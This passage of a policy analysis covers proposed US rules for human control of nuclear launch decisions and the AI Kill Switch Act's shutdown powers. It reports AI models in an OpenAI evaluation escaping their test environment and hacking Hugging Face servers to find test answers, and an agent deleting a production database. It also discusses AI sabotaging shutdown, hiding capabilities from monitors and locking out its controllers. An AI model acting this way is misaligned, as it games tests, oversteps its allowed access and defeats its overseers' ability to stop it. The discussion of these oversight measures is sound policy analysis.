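None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's text was still the committee's version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the House's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let Congress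 combine the NDAA with a stopgap bill to fund the government beyond 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Thune thought the defence bill could pass if it was attached to other legislation. The two parties were still arguing about military funding and operations against Iran, and the nuclear clause had to survive those negotiations, after Lieu's funding ban failed to survive negotiations in 2024.

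### Objections to the ban

The most common objection is that a ban is redundant. Military leaders told Fox News in 2023 that they already kept humans in charge, as Kasperowicz noted. But those officials were AI advisers at Central Command describing tactical decisions, and that regional command does not run the nuclear arsenal, so their assurance is weak evidence about nuclear launch. The posture review is better evidence that the rule already existed. Still, redundancy is a minor objection, because a ban would barely affect the Pentagon if it never intends to automate a launch, and would matter a great deal if a future administration changed its mind.

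A more serious complaint is that the ban covers only the launch decision, while AI is more likely to enter the process earlier, in warnings and advice. Gillibrand's bill would partly address this by banning AI from targeting. Warnings are harder to regulate. Encode supports allowing AI in early warning, and Congress took the same view in Section 1638. There is a good argument for this, since a system that can tell a missile from sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision. But the benefit depends on people still being able to check the system's answer. A sensible rule might let AI analyse the data but require separate evidence, from a different kind of sensor and not dependent on the same software, before anyone asks the president to decide whether to launch. Neither Lieu's bill nor Section 1638 contains such a requirement.

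Some strategists think automation could make the country safer. Nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal War on the Rocks in 2019 that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy might then hope to destroy American leaders before they could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin proposed considering an AI system with responses decided in advance, so that no enemy could expect to escape retaliation. Lieu's bill would prohibit using such a system.

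Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, said soon afterwards that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. A surprise attack would also be unlikely to destroy the missile submarines that the United States keeps hidden at sea. Their crews still need a valid order, so Lowther and McGiffin have identified a real weakness, but the government can address it by protecting its communications and making sure that someone with authority survives. An automatic system seems a bad trade because it would reduce the risk of a successful surprise attack, which is probably small already, and add the risk of a war that nobody chose.

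### Asking China for the same commitment

An American ban would not apply to other countries' weapons, and progress on those has come from presidents. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said so. The understanding was not a treaty and included no definitions or means of checking compliance.

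On 15 September 2026, shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump, Lieu and Markey wrote to Trump asking him to get a commitment from Xi on the same point. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, in a letter that IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) quotes at length. They cited Section 1638 as proof that the United States already follows this principle, and argued that China should too.

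The letter makes the American position sound firmer than it is. It states that the United States "already requires" that AI should not compromise the principle of a human in the loop, but Section 1638 only declares a policy. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why Beijing should accept a binding rule when Congress had rejected one. The letter does not accuse China of having automated its launch decisions.

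Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could help if an AI system caused a false alarm, but it is meant for use after something has gone wrong. They came closer to the letter's request when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

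A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so by Bessent's account Lieu and Markey got roughly what they asked for, and the agreement covers conventional attacks too. However, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or the letter, and nothing shows that the letter influenced Trump. "Involved" is also a low standard, since an officer who presses a button because a machine recommends it is involved even if the officer had no real chance to refuse. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

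Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen that day and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no concrete steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue would be an obvious place to negotiate a written commitment on AI and nuclear launch, and it would include Russia, which was not a party to the Lima understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

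## A government power to shut down AI systems

On 23 July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It would require the companies behind the largest commercial AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks.

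### Which companies it covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, so a business that merely uses ChatGPT shouldn't have to worry.

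A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update them every year. It would also have to consider whether to require less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk".

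### What counts as an incident

A covered incident is any of four events that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws):

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
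3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator".

The bill's examples of the last are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting its monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

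Only the second kind of incident has a damage threshold. A customer service chatbot that tries to prolong conversations instead of solving problems is pursuing an unintended goal, so on a literal reading it is a loss-of-control scenario. A sensible Secretary would not shut the chatbot down, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it refers to an AI system's goals, and many failures come from the means a system uses to pursue them. Lieu's August op-ed describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The agent was presumably supposed to fix the mismatch, but not by deleting the database. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) paraphrased the definition as a risky *action*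 that the developer did not intend, which would cover the deletion. The bill's wording covers it only if the agent disobeyed an instruction in a setting that counts as high-stakes.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and could go as far as a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then check the company's compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

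A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Keeping the order in force makes sense, because an appeal that suspended it would leave a dangerous system running. But a company wrongly shut down would lose days of business, and the bill offers no compensation.

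Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford to ignore an order for long. The largest developers earn far more, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to make them comply.

The reporting deadline is poorly suited to an emergency power. A company could lawfully wait two weeks before telling the department about a system that had resisted shutdown, and until then the Secretary might not know there was a reason to issue an order.

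### Working the Hugging Face breach through the bill

In his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu says the bill addresses problems caused by two events. In the first, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They got out of their sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find the test answers. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face reported the attack, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

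The bill's exclusion for structured testing may exempt this breach. OpenAI called the breach part of "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, and the models were trying to pass that evaluation throughout. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not in one. On this reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the models left the sealed environment, even though OpenAI had not ended the evaluation.

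The second reading better fits the exclusion's likely purpose, which is to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report each result. There is no good reason to extend that protection to a break-in at another company. Still, the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a respectable argument.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. His staff probably wrote the exclusion without this case in mind, but the sponsors did not remove it before introducing the bill.

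It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the more capable of the two models. A strict version of this reading would exempt even a released model in its first year, because it would have earned nothing the year before. However, the bill defines a covered system only by its computing cost, and the release and revenue tests apply to the company. If OpenAI qualifies through its existing products, its duties extend to any of its systems that cost enough to develop. That seems the better reading of the text, although Lieu's office weakens it by describing the bill's target as incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue".

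Even then, CISA would have to decide which kind of incident it was. Lieu describes the model as trying to finish its homework, and OpenAI had given it the goal of passing the test. The department would therefore probably have to argue that the models had altered or subverted their restrictions.

### The Commerce Department's order

The second event began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reported that the department lifted the controls later that month.

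The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). In a letter on 18 June, Lieu and three colleagues, including Obernolte, asked the department for its legal basis, its standards of evidence and its criteria for restoring access. They warned that the order might set a precedent for other developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

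Lieu's bill would not have given the Secretary of Homeland Security power to act in this case. A flaw that researchers find in a model's safeguards is not a covered incident unless the model also does something on the list. The bill also does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so the department could issue the same order again.

### A risk or an incident

The bill lets the Secretary act only after a covered incident has occurred, but Lieu describes it more broadly. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), his op-ed of 14 August, he wrote that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The first news report, reproduced in his office's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on the technical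 measures that CISA should consider.

The difference between Lieu's wording and the bill is large for a model that does what its users ask. Suppose CISA learned that a popular model gave reliable instructions for making a deadly virus, without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own. Under Lieu's wording, the Secretary could order it offline that day, but under the bill the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. The difference is small for a model that deceives its monitors, because concealment is a covered incident under the bill even if it harms nobody.

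Requiring an incident first protects companies from a government that acts on speculation. Lieu's version would allow earlier action, but it would need a standard of evidence for risk, which he complained the June order lacked.

He also promises that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill requires a proportionate response, which doesn't oblige the Secretary to try milder measures first.

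### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect these open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem", because the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded, but he did not rule out making them "part of the alert system" later.

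The text covers slightly more than he suggested. A cloud company that hosted an open-weight model for paying customers could meet all three tests if it earned enough from doing so. When CISA updates the definitions, it must also consider how companies make weights available, so it might extend the rules to more developers.

No rule would let the government shut down a copy on somebody's own computer, though. The most it could do after release is order American hosts to stop offering the model. It would have even less influence over a foreign developer such as China's Moonshot AI. CNBC mentioned Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 as a model that officials were considering restricting. If the government shut down an American model, some users might switch to a downloadable one that nobody could shut down.

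### Lieu's case for the bill

Lieu argues in the August op-ed that off switches are ordinary. Factories, subways, power grids and jet skis have them, and the owner of a stolen iPhone can erase it remotely. Regulators also recall dangerous toys and cars. He also argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," citing the June order, when Washington had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

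The second argument is better. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can already take a hosted model offline, so the switch largely exists for such models, but the government lacked rules for using it. The jet ski comparison also leaves out how many people depend on the machine. Stopping a widely used model could disrupt thousands of businesses rather than strand one rider, so the measures for moving customers to a backup matter.

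Lieu also cites a poll from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger AI regulation, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. As Lieu reports it, the question was about companies' ability to do this, not about letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, which is more contentious and may have less support.

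### Critics who want less, and supporters who want more

Jeff Charles's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, ran under a headline warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the Secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials and answer to a court. But the definition of loss of control is so broad that an administration hostile to a company could probably find an incident, and the company would be offline while it appealed. Adding a damage threshold, at least for full shutdowns, would reduce this danger.

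Luke O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares the required switch to a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. O'Grady concedes that the risks differ, since the chip endangered secrets and a kill switch endangers a service people rely on. The analogy is also weak because the bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no access to it.

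O'Grady's worry about foreign customers is more convincing. In the same CyberScoop op-ed, he asks which foreign government would want American AI agents that Washington could force offline, and the June order was aimed at foreign nationals. He also thinks that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that the testing exclusion leaves out the incidents that prompted the bill. He would prefer mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules.

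In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss the idea, writing that "good science fiction makes for bad policy." They open with an AI that has locked out its human controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. In that scenario, a switch that relies on software the AI controls would fail when people needed it. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but it doesn't require them to test that ability against a system that resists.

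Several members of Congress and candidates now support kill switches. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what and when. Lieu's bill names the official who would use the power, but leaves CISA to decide much of what it would apply to and when.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but said "more work is needed" on the risk of human extinction. A shutdown order is useful only while people can still carry it out, so it cannot replace rules on what companies may build.

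### Preemption and the bills that compete with Lieu's

Without a federal framework, AI companies are subject mainly to state laws and general statutes. The Task Force took no side on whether Congress should override those state laws, and the dispute grew after its report. In early December 2025, lawmakers kept a preemption clause out of the NDAA, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order restricting state regulation of AI.

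In *Rep Lieu Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025), Lieu called the order unconstitutional and said only Congress can preempt state laws. But he also said that month that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", Broadband Breakfast reported.

He had also just become co-chair of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The commission prepares policy for Democrats, unlike the bipartisan expert body he proposed in 2023.

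In June 2026 Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the Task Force, and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state rules for three years. Lieu and his co-chairs rejected it on 4 June. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", but they did not name a clause they wanted changed. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

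Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would set a federal ceiling on regulation in those areas, and Lieu said on 9 November that he would reject a federal ceiling. According to his office's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he had called in September for a committee to consider a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, apparently this one, but did not endorse it.

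Trahan moved closer to his position on 19 November with an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and override only weaker ones. No revised bill had appeared by the end of the month.

Lieu's pitch to industry is harder to reconcile with a federal floor. On 9 November he asked companies whether they would rather have rules from Washington or from all 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under a floor, companies would get both, since any state could still add stricter rules. They would gain a common minimum, but the single national rulebook they want would require a ceiling that states could not exceed.

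He is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", with its own federal floor. The bill could address dangers before a model does harm, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly doesn't do, and it would meet part of O'Grady's demand for mandatory testing.

### The last weeks of this Congress

Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair by acclamation on 18 November, and he will help set the House's agenda when they take control in January. On 19 November, Moran, Don Beyer and California Democrat George Whitesides founded a bipartisan caucus to promote AI safety legislation, according to Whitesides' office (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026).

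Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could pass in that time. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, Lieu will have to introduce it again.
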